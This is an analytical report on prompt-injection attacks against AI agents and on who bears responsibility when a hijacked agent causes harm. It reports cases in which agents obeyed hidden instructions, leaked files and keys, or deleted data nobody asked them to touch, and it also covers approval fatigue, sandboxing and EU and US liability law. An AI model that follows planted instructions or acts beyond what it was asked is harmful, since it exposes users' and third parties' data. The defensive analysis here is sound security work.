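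Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. The first figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. The contrast suggests that people exercise judgement when they can evaluate the decision, though they may also ask for more changes to a plan simply because no work has been done yet. Sixty-two per cent of users have at some time skipped permission checks entirely or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off.

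Anthropic's third comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison included only accounts that had agreed to share their data, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions, which are presumably riskier than ordinary ones.

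All of this evidence comes from a company defending a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than someone guarding a company's database. The dangerous commands came from the study's designers, and a classifier may do better on obvious danger than on steps that each look harmless, like those in Rehberger's attack on auto mode. Anthropic notes that its data cover only Claude Code, so they may not apply to its other apps, where auto mode is also becoming the default. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking users for approval, but pointed out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

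Independent evidence supports the broader finding that scrutiny fades. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows people who review code changes proposed by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65 per cent began approving more and scrutinising less. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed in the previous task, and one of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

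To reduce the strain on reviewers, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that organisations rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI to keep their skills, and separate the person who approves an action from the person who benefits from it. A company with a security team could do this for a few important decisions, but a freelancer could not. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is reasonable if such changes come up a few times a week and the reviewer hasn't already answered dozens of prompts that day.

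### Limits that work while nobody is watching

A sandbox can protect users even when they are too tired to check each command. If the agent can reach only a copy of the project, the user need not judge every command run inside the sandbox. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cuts Claude Code's approval prompts by 84 per cent. Fifty prompts would become eight, leaving the user more attention for each. But the protection depends on the sandbox's configuration, and a sandbox that includes the user's home folder and stored passwords protects very little.

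The next measure is to restrict outgoing connections. An agent that can contact only a short list of addresses cannot send files to an attacker's server. The list should leave out any site where strangers can post or store files, or the agent should at least have no write access there, because an attacker can collect stolen data from such a site as easily as from their own server. Comment and Control sent its stolen keys out through GitHub itself.

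An operator can also withhold credentials. An agent that reviews code needs to read the code, but seldom needs the key that publishes the finished product. If the agent does need a key, software outside the sandbox can hold it and attach it to permitted requests, so the model never receives it. Hostile text might still cause the agent to misuse the key through a permitted request, but the attacker could not copy the key for later use.

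Most users already say they want such limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62 per cent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 82 per cent were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Without a sandbox, though, a user's refusal doesn't restrict the agent until somebody changes the settings. Wu and colleagues found that 53 per cent of developers restrict their agents' access. Developers who gave agents more freedom were no more likely to use safeguards.

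Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out helps in deciding what to restrict. Removing any one of the three prevents a leak, though other harms remain:

| What the operator removes | Example | What hostile text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | A research agent that browses in a fresh profile, signed in to nothing | Distort its findings or waste paid computing time |
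| Untrusted content | An agent that works only on records written by staff | Little, unless staff paste in text from outside |
| A way out | An assistant that summarises email but cannot send messages, open links or load images | Falsify the summary |

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files without leaking any. If a task needs all three, Meta requires human approval or some other reliable check.

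That exception covers much of what people buy agents for. An assistant that answers email, for example, reads strangers' messages, has access to the rest of the inbox and sends replies. Human approval is then the fallback, and Anthropic's study and the data injection attacks both show how weak it can be. Approval is more likely to work if requests are rare and display facts from the harness's own records, such as the recipient's actual address and the files attached, instead of the model's account of them. The rule also applies to only one session at a time, so an agent that keeps notes between sessions may carry hostile text from a harmless session into one with access to private data.

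Some defences make forged text less useful without reducing the agent's access. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a system for healthcare in which the harness attaches the sender's identity to each message and labels outside content as untrusted. It claims only that the labels reduce the risk, because they work only if the model follows them. ChatGPT's Atlas browser resisted the attack on page buttons by giving each button a random identifier that an attacker could not guess. The Hacker News reported that, in tests of a similar idea on structured data, random tags cut the success rate of forged data from about 49 to 29 per cent. Tracking the origin of every piece of data stopped the attack completely, but the agents then finished only about a third of their ordinary tasks.

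In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that makes a similar trade-off. It restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages, so a hijacked conversation cannot leak data by requesting an address that the attacker controls. It also turned off functions that OpenAI could not make safe in this way, including agent mode and deep research. Users therefore get older information and lose much of ChatGPT's ability to act as an agent. OpenAI intended the mode for a small group at high risk, such as executives and security staff. Hostile text in a stored page can still distort the answer, because the mode only limits what data can leave the conversation.

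Backups and version control let a user undo an agent's deletions and unwanted edits. They don't help with a leak, because nobody can take back a file or a password that an attacker has already copied.

### Responding to an exploit that has no CVE

Suppose a company with 60 code repositories reads in April 2026 about Comment and Control, and uses one of the affected code reviewers. No CVE exists, so its vulnerability scanner reports nothing. The company would have to work through the problem by hand, in roughly this order:

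1. **Find where the agent runs.** An engineer searches the job definitions in every repository, including neglected ones, for the reviewer's name. Say that it turns up in 12, two of them public.
2. **Cut off strangers.** The engineer suspends the reviewer in the two public repositories, where anyone can post. This has to come before the company replaces any keys, because a job that is still exposed could leak the new keys too.
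3. **Save the logs.** GitHub deletes job logs after 90 days by default. By 15 April, when the attack became public, records from before mid-January would already be gone, although Anthropic had received its report in October.
4. **Check versions and settings.** Nine repositories might fetch the latest version each time, while three are pinned to one that predates the repair. The engineer also lists the keys that each job receives and checks whether any job passes them to outsiders' pull requests.
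5. **Replace the keys.** The company issues new keys for everything that the exposed jobs could read, and cancels the old ones. Creating a new key does not by itself disable the old one.
6. **Look for earlier theft.** The engineer searches comments, issues and saved logs for leaked keys, then asks each service that issued a key for its record of use. Activity from an unfamiliar address, or an unexplained rise in the bill for AI services, would suggest that somebody had copied one.
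7. **Restart with less access.** The reviewer returns with narrower keys, and only for changes proposed by people the company trusts. Someone then watches the new keys' use for several weeks.

Finding nothing in step six is only mildly reassuring, since an attacker may have deleted the comment and some logs no longer exist. The company should replace the keys anyway, because wrongly assuming they are safe would do more harm than replacing them. Anyone testing the published exploit should use a private copy with a dummy key.

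Many companies would lack the logs they need to investigate an exploit. Only 20 per cent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they log or audit what their agents do. An operator without records can still cut access and replace keys, but may never learn whether anybody used the flaw.

### The shorter version for a consumer

Someone who uses an assistant at home cannot inspect the vendor's logs and may not be able to see which version of the model is running. They can still change what the assistant can reach, and a flaw in Claude for Chrome shows why this matters. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Manifold Security had found that any other extension installed in the browser could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. This happened silently if the user had switched on the "Act without asking" setting.

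On hearing of an exploit like this, the user can:

- turn off any setting that lets the assistant act without asking
- disconnect email, files and payment accounts until the vendor has explained what it fixed
- install updates, and remove browser extensions that they don't need
- check sent messages, recent orders and the list of apps connected to their accounts
- change any password that the assistant could have read, and sign out of other devices.

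The first item gives some protection, but less than its name suggests, because people rarely refuse a prompt. Disconnecting the accounts does more, because it works even if the user notices nothing. For everyday use, a separate browser profile that is signed in to nothing important gives much the same protection as a sandbox and requires no technical skill. The assistant then cannot read the user's email or buy things with a saved card, so the user has to do those tasks personally.

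## Whether a documented warning moves responsibility to the user

Vendors often warn users in their documentation to keep an agent away from sensitive files and accounts. If a user ignores the advice and an attacker then steals something, the vendor can point to the warning. How far that excuses the vendor depends on what the warning required and whether the user could realistically have done it.

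### The file theft from Claude Cowork

On 12 January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, a version of Claude Code for general office work. Users connect a folder on their computer, and Claude can read, edit and create files in it. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) offered the product to "anyone—not just developers" and suggested using it to sort a downloads folder or list expenses from a pile of screenshots. Fortune (2026) also described it as meant for people who don't program. Cowork was a research preview, at first only for subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month.

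Two days later the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a demonstration of file theft. In the first test, a user connects a folder of property documents and gives Cowork an outside document that contains hidden instructions. When the user asks for an analysis, Cowork sends a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers to the attacker's account without asking for approval. That test used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but Opus 4.5 leaked customer records in a second test. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, did not publish a success rate.

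Anthropic knew about the weakness before it launched Cowork, and the weakness was still open at launch. Johann Rehberger had reported on 25 October 2025, 79 days earlier, that hostile content could make Claude's chat send out a user's data in the same way. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed his report within an hour as a model safety issue outside its scope. Five days later it accepted that such leaks were in scope and blamed a fault in its process. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic changed its position after Rehberger had published the attack.

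Anthropic's help page for Cowork gave users this advice, among other tips:

- "Avoid granting access to local files with sensitive information, like financial documents."
- "Monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection."

Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, objected to the second tip on launch day, two days before anyone had demonstrated the theft. He did not think it was fair to ask this of "regular non-programmer users". PromptArmor's demonstration supports his objection. The instructions were invisible to anyone reading the document, and the only sign of the theft was a command inside a panel. By the time a user had opened the panel and understood the command, the file would probably have been stolen.

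The first tip is clearer but conflicts with the product's purpose. Cowork can't make a list of expenses without financial information. A user could have Cowork sort a downloads folder safely by first removing everything sensitive, but that is much of the work they wanted Cowork to do.

Anthropic was right to mention prompt injection in the launch announcement, let users choose which folders to share, and run Cowork in an isolated environment. Willison called the warnings honest. But Anthropic also wrote in the announcement that Claude would "ask before taking any significant actions", which users could reasonably have expected to include sending their loan documents to a stranger. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic planned to limit the Cowork environment's access to sensitive files and its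 use of the vulnerable service.

### What current warnings ask of users

Anthropic's advice had become much more detailed by late November 2026. Its *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends a dedicated working folder, backups, and manual approval for tasks that involve sensitive accounts or where mistakes would be hard to undo. Users "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should instead watch for files or websites they never mentioned. That is easier to act on than "suspicious actions", although both tips from January are still there. Anthropic describes the chance of an attack as "non-zero", which could mean one task in ten or one in a billion.

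Under the heading "Your responsibility", Anthropic tells users: "You remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude performed on your behalf." It lists purchases, messages and scheduled tasks among these actions, though it says on the same page that users cannot monitor scheduled tasks in real time. The sentence is also ambiguous in the most important case, when an agent pays an attacker. The agent is then acting for the attacker, so a user could argue that Claude did not make the payment on their behalf. Anthropic does not address this.

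Other vendors ask for similar care. In December 2025 OpenAI advised users of its Atlas browser to keep the agent signed out of websites where possible, give it narrow instructions, and check what it asks them to confirm. Microsoft warned in November 2025 that hostile content could lead the experimental agent features in Windows to steal data or install malware. It left those features off by default, so even users who ignore the warning aren't exposed to these risks unless an administrator turns the features on.

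### Preventing, blaming and paying

Calling the vendor or the user "responsible" can mean that they could have prevented the harm most easily, that they deserve blame for it, or that they should pay for it. These are often different parties. A driver's insurer pays for a crash it could not have prevented, and a manufacturer may owe compensation for a defect it doesn't deserve blame for.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose a million people use an agent, an attack hits one in 10,000 of them each year, and each victim loses $2,000. The total loss is $200,000 a year, or 20 cents per user. If every user spent five minutes a year moving sensitive files, and their time were worth $20 an hour, the precaution would cost about $1.67 each, or $1.67 million in total. A repair that cost the vendor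 $100,000 would be much cheaper.

Some users have far more to lose. The five-minute precaution is worthwhile for anyone who would lose more than about $17,000 in an attack, because a one-in-10,000 chance of that loss outweighs the $1.67 their time is worth. The vendor cannot easily identify these users, so a warning is a sensible way to reach them. The vendor is therefore usually the cheapest avoider of the common risk, while some users are the cheapest avoiders of an unusual one. The case for relying on users is weaker if the precaution works only some of the time, as with spotting a hijacked agent.

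The argument for holding users responsible is that they chose to give the agent access, were warned of the danger, and benefit from the convenience. Each point has some merit. A person who connects a folder of tax returns to save an hour's work has accepted a risk for their own gain. Adults also have good reason to want some products that carry risk, and vendors might withdraw useful agents if they were held responsible for every loss.

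But users can grant access without knowingly accepting the risk. The Cowork user chose a folder and had no way of knowing that Anthropic had left open a route for stealing its contents. A warning counts for less when it is vague or users never see it. The vendor also gains from the access, since it sells more subscriptions when an agent can reach more of a customer's work.

Vendors set the defaults and know far more than users about how often their protections fail. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its auto-mode classifier's miss rates, which no user could have measured. This knowledge makes it harder for a vendor to justify relying on users to catch what its protections miss, especially now that Anthropic's own study has found that people approve most of the dangerous commands they see. But a vendor cannot know whether a spreadsheet contains a shopping list or a payroll, and it may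 be unable to stop a customer from pasting in a stranger's text.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how human operators often take the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. The term comes from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing situation. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, though the automation had helped put them in that position.

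A person who approves the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon is in a similar position, and so is a Cowork user whom the vendor asked to notice hidden instructions. Elish's idea is less useful for a user who did have control, because it identifies misplaced blame and such a user may be blamed fairly.

Who should pay depends partly on who can bear the loss. The vendor in the example could compensate all the victims for 20 cents per user a year, while a single victim would have to bear a $2,000 loss. The usual objection is that careful users would then subsidise careless ones, who would have less reason to take care. Compensating careless users for only part of their loss answers much of that objection. A small vendor may be unable to pay at all, so insurance would matter more there. The attacker deserves most of the blame and ought to pay first, but victims can rarely identify the attacker.

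### A consumer, a developer and a company

Suppose a consumer connects her downloads folder to an agent, leaves the settings alone, and asks it to fill in a form she found online. Hidden text in the form makes the agent send out her bank statements. She used the product as advertised, so she deserves little blame, and the vendor could have prevented the theft more easily than she could. A help-page warning to keep financial documents away from the agent changes little, since the vendor could expect a downloads folder to contain some.

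Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Apostol that people with strong technical skills know how to isolate an agent and avoid risky connections, while Cowork's intended users generally don't. But in the study by Li, Dai and colleagues, technical knowledge did not help people notice attacks, so an expert in the consumer's place might well have missed this attack.

The second user is a developer who switches the protections off. Anthropic tells users that in Cowork's "Skip all approvals" mode, "nothing checks its actions". Willison admits that he habitually runs Claude Code with its permission checks off, using a setting with the word "dangerously" in its name. Anyone who turns on a setting with that name has been warned. A developer who knowingly turns off the protections on a machine full of passwords deserves much more of the blame than the consumer does.

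A developer who turns off approval prompts is responsible only for the harm that choice contributed to. The Cowork theft in January needed no approval, so it would have worked even against someone who kept every prompt on. A vendor that blames the developer for turning off the prompts should have to show that they would have stopped the attack. The vendor could also have allowed the mode without prompts only inside a sandbox, which would have kept most of the convenience. And a customer whose data the agent leaks never accepted any risk.

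The third user is a company that ignored a specific warning, such as Google's advisory for owners to upgrade Gemini CLI and review their jobs. Suppose a company with a security team received the notice, did nothing for two months, and then had the keys to its code repository stolen. After the notice, the company could have prevented the theft more easily than anyone else, and it had the staff to do so. It should bear most of its own loss, although Google would still be responsible for any harm the flaw caused before the notice.

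Organisations can also write better warnings for their staff than vendors can. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* warns users that connecting the wrong folder could expose student records, credentials and research data, with no audit trail. Staff can tell from that which folders to leave out, but the warning does not settle who is responsible for a mistake. Syracuse also notes that users may not fully understand how much access they are granting, and an organisation with that concern is better placed than its staff to restrict the tool.

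For similar reasons, CISA, the US cyber security agency, asks software makers to take ownership of their customers' security. This is one of the voluntary "secure by design" principles in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which CISA and partner agencies first published in 2023. CISA criticises vendors that ship open settings with a "hardening guide" listing what customers should lock down. It would rather they shipped secure settings with a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of each change. Cowork's limits on folders and outgoing connections fitted this approach, while the advice to keep financial documents away from the agent was closer to a hardening guide.

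### US law on warnings and design

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, but courts often rely on the Restatements, summaries of legal rules published by the American Law Institute, a private body. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) treats defective design and inadequate warnings as separate defects. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The same test applies to instructions and warnings. A vendor can therefore give an adequate warning and still be liable for a defective design.

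The 1965 Restatement of Torts let sellers assume that people would read and obey a warning, and it did not consider a product defective if it was safe when used as instructed. The American Law Institute dropped that rule in 1998 because users may not see a warning, may be inattentive, or may have little motivation to follow it. Under the 1998 version, a manufacturer that can reasonably remove a risk by changing the design generally has to do so, and a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place is not a substitute.

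In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*, a Texas case from the same year, a mechanic tried to mount a tyre on a rim of the wrong size, and the tyre exploded and injured him. A label on the tyre warned against exactly that, with a picture, and was far more specific than advice to look out for suspicious actions. The state's supreme court still upheld the verdict against the manufacturer, because the jury had evidence of a safer design that other makers already used.

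Under this test, a victim of the Cowork theft would have to propose a reasonable alternative design. Rehberger had published one in October 2025, suggesting that Anthropic allow Claude's code environment to communicate only with the logged-in user's own account. The claimant would need to show only that a practical change would have blocked this method of theft, not that Anthropic could have stopped Claude from following hostile text.

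A product liability claim over a leak still faces two obstacles. First, the Restatement defines a product mainly as a tangible object, and courts disagree about whether software qualifies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its messages, but that decision came before trial and does not bind other courts. Second, product liability mostly covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, and a stolen file usually remains on its owner's disk. Most claims over a leak would have to use contract, negligence or privacy law instead.

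The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair business practices. One part of its test is whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury, which is close to asking whether they could have followed the warning. The advice to spot hidden instructions would be a weak defense under that test. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, though, so they depend on the Commission to bring a case.

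Decisions about other automated products suggest how a court might treat a warning. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had been reaching for his dropped phone, although Tesla had told drivers to stay attentive. The jury found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The driver's plain disregard of the warning reduced Tesla's share of the responsibility but did not remove it. The victims were bystanders, however, and a jury might be less generous to a user suing over harm from their own carelessness.

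In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong advice its website chatbot gave about bereavement fares. The correct rule was on another page of the same site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. The case was small and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply fairly directly to a vendor that promises in an announcement that its agent will ask before significant actions and explains on a help page when the agent may act without asking.

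### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without fault, so a claimant has to prove that a defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

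A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its intended purpose, its presentation and the needs of its intended users. Advertising an agent to people who don't program therefore raises the standard it has to meet.

According to the directive's preamble, which guides courts but is not binding, unlike the articles, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The preamble also treats some misuse as reasonably foreseeable, such as misuse caused by a machine operator's "lack of concentration". A user who stops reading an AI agent's permission prompts after the fiftieth is a close parallel.

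Weak cybersecurity can also make a product defective, for example if the product fails to meet safety-related security requirements. Some of those requirements may come from the duties that the Cyber Resilience Act imposes from December 2027. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), a manufacturer is no less liable because a hacker exploited a vulnerability. The injured person's own fault can reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the developer who switched off the protections might recover less than the consumer.

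Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of evidence, and that the court may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. This could give the claimant logs and internal test results that only the vendor holds. A manufacturer can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. That would be hard to argue for prompt injection, which vendors describe in their own help pages.

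The limits on damage matter most for hijacked agents. The table shows how the directive's rules apply to a few cases, assuming the product was defective and the new rules apply.

| What the hijacked agent does | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Sends a private loan document to a stranger | Not covered by itself. Data protection law may allow a claim |
| Transfers the user's money to an attacker | Probably not covered, as a purely financial loss |
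| Deletes family photographs with no backup | Covered, including the cost of recovering them |
| Deletes photographs that the user can restore free of charge | Usually no loss to compensate |
| Deletes files used partly for freelance work | Not covered, because any professional use excludes data |
| Deletes a company's customer records | Not covered, because only natural persons can claim |

The file theft from Cowork belongs in the first row, and Anthropic's own example of prompt injection, in which an email tells Claude to transfer $1,000, belongs in the second. The directive is strict about warnings but does not cover these two harms, which are the ones users of agents hear most about. It would do more for someone whose agent wiped a personal disk.

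Victims of a leak can seek compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation if an organisation broke the rules on handling their data. In December 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a successful attack does not prove that the agency's security was inadequate. But the agency had to prove that its security was appropriate, and a victim's well-founded fear of misuse could count as damage. A consumer could try the same kind of claim against an AI agent's vendor if the vendor determines how the agent processes personal data. A general warning on a help page would be weak evidence that the vendor's security was appropriate.

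Cowork was on sale before the new rules' start date of 9 December 2026, so the old rules from 1985 would generally apply to it, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. Vendors update agents constantly, and courts will have to decide which updates are substantial enough.

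Member states must also pass their own laws. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The Bundestag then passed Germany's law in October, according to SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that from 9 December the law would cover apps and AI systems and let consumers claim for lost data. Ireland had promised to meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

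These delays affect claimants because a person generally cannot sue a company under a directive that their country has not yet put into law, though courts must interpret existing national law to match it as far as they can. Until the directive is part of national law in both countries, the same attack could lead to compensation in Germany and a long legal dispute in France.

The EU planned a second law that would have made it easier to sue over AI under national rules on fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Victims whose losses fall outside the product rules must therefore rely on ordinary national law. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 that strict product liability should cover software and AI systems. Its consultation runs until January 2027,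 and it expects to report late that year.

### Where vendors' terms stop working

Consumer software terms commonly provide the product "as is" and cap the vendor's liability at a small sum, often about what the customer has recently paid. Some make users responsible for what happens under their account, much as Anthropic's help page does. Such terms are often enforceable between a vendor and a business customer with lawyers, and the price may reflect them. When a company's agent is hijacked, the contract will determine who bears many of the losses.

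Disclaimers and liability limits work less well against consumers. Under the Restatement, a manufacturer of new products cannot use a disclaimer to escape an otherwise valid claim for personal injury, but this rule does not cover lost data or money. In the EU, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability under the new Product Liability Directive, and a court may strike out a clause that leaves a consumer with no effective remedy under separate rules on unfair terms.

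A vendor's terms do not bind a client who never agreed to them. If a hijacked assistant forwards that client's medical letter, the client has not accepted the risk and can pursue whoever broke a duty to protect the letter, and that may well be the user. A freelance adviser who connects client files to an agent may owe those clients care and confidentiality whatever the vendor did, and the vendor's warning makes it harder for the adviser to claim that the danger was unforeseeable. A warning can therefore increase the user's legal exposure to others even if it does little to protect the vendor.

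A sentence that makes the user responsible for "all actions" also differs from a warning, because it assigns the loss without giving the user any new way to avoid it. A court asking whether the user could have done something about the danger will learn more from the permission prompt than from that sentence.

### When a warning does shift some responsibility

A warning should count against a user only if it named the action, the data at risk and the likely result. For Cowork, a useful warning would have told users that hidden text in a downloaded document could make Claude send files from the connected folder to someone else. Users could then have decided to put nothing else in the folder. A warning that the risk is "non-zero" doesn't tell them what precaution to take.

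The user also has to see the warning in time. The best time to show it is when the user adds an outside document to a session that already has access to private files. A notice at installation comes too early for most people to remember, and a change to a help page, such as the note Anthropic added to the documentation of its GitHub reviewer, may not reach existing users. Vendors keep records of what their products displayed and when, so it is fair to expect them to prove that the user saw the warning.

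To move responsibility to the user, a warning must also be one they can follow while still using the product as advertised. Limiting Cowork to a dedicated folder is a reasonable request for someone sorting holiday photographs. It protects much less of a user's information when they are making a list of expenses, an example from the launch announcement, because the receipts themselves are sensitive. For a task like that, the vendor has to supply the protection, and no wording of the warning will move much of the responsibility to the user.

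Finally, the warning needs to be paired with a safe default. Users who miss or misunderstand the warning should then stay protected, and those who take the risk will have actively accepted it. Microsoft's Windows agents met this condition because they were off by default. Cowork partly met it in January, since users had to choose a folder, but after that the theft required no further decision from them.

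If all four conditions hold, a user who goes ahead should bear a good part of the loss from the danger the warning described. The plainest example is a developer who turns off every check after a clear notice, when a working sandbox is available. The vendor would still be responsible for an attack that would have succeeded with the checks on, and both the user and the vendor may owe something to other people whose data the agent exposed.
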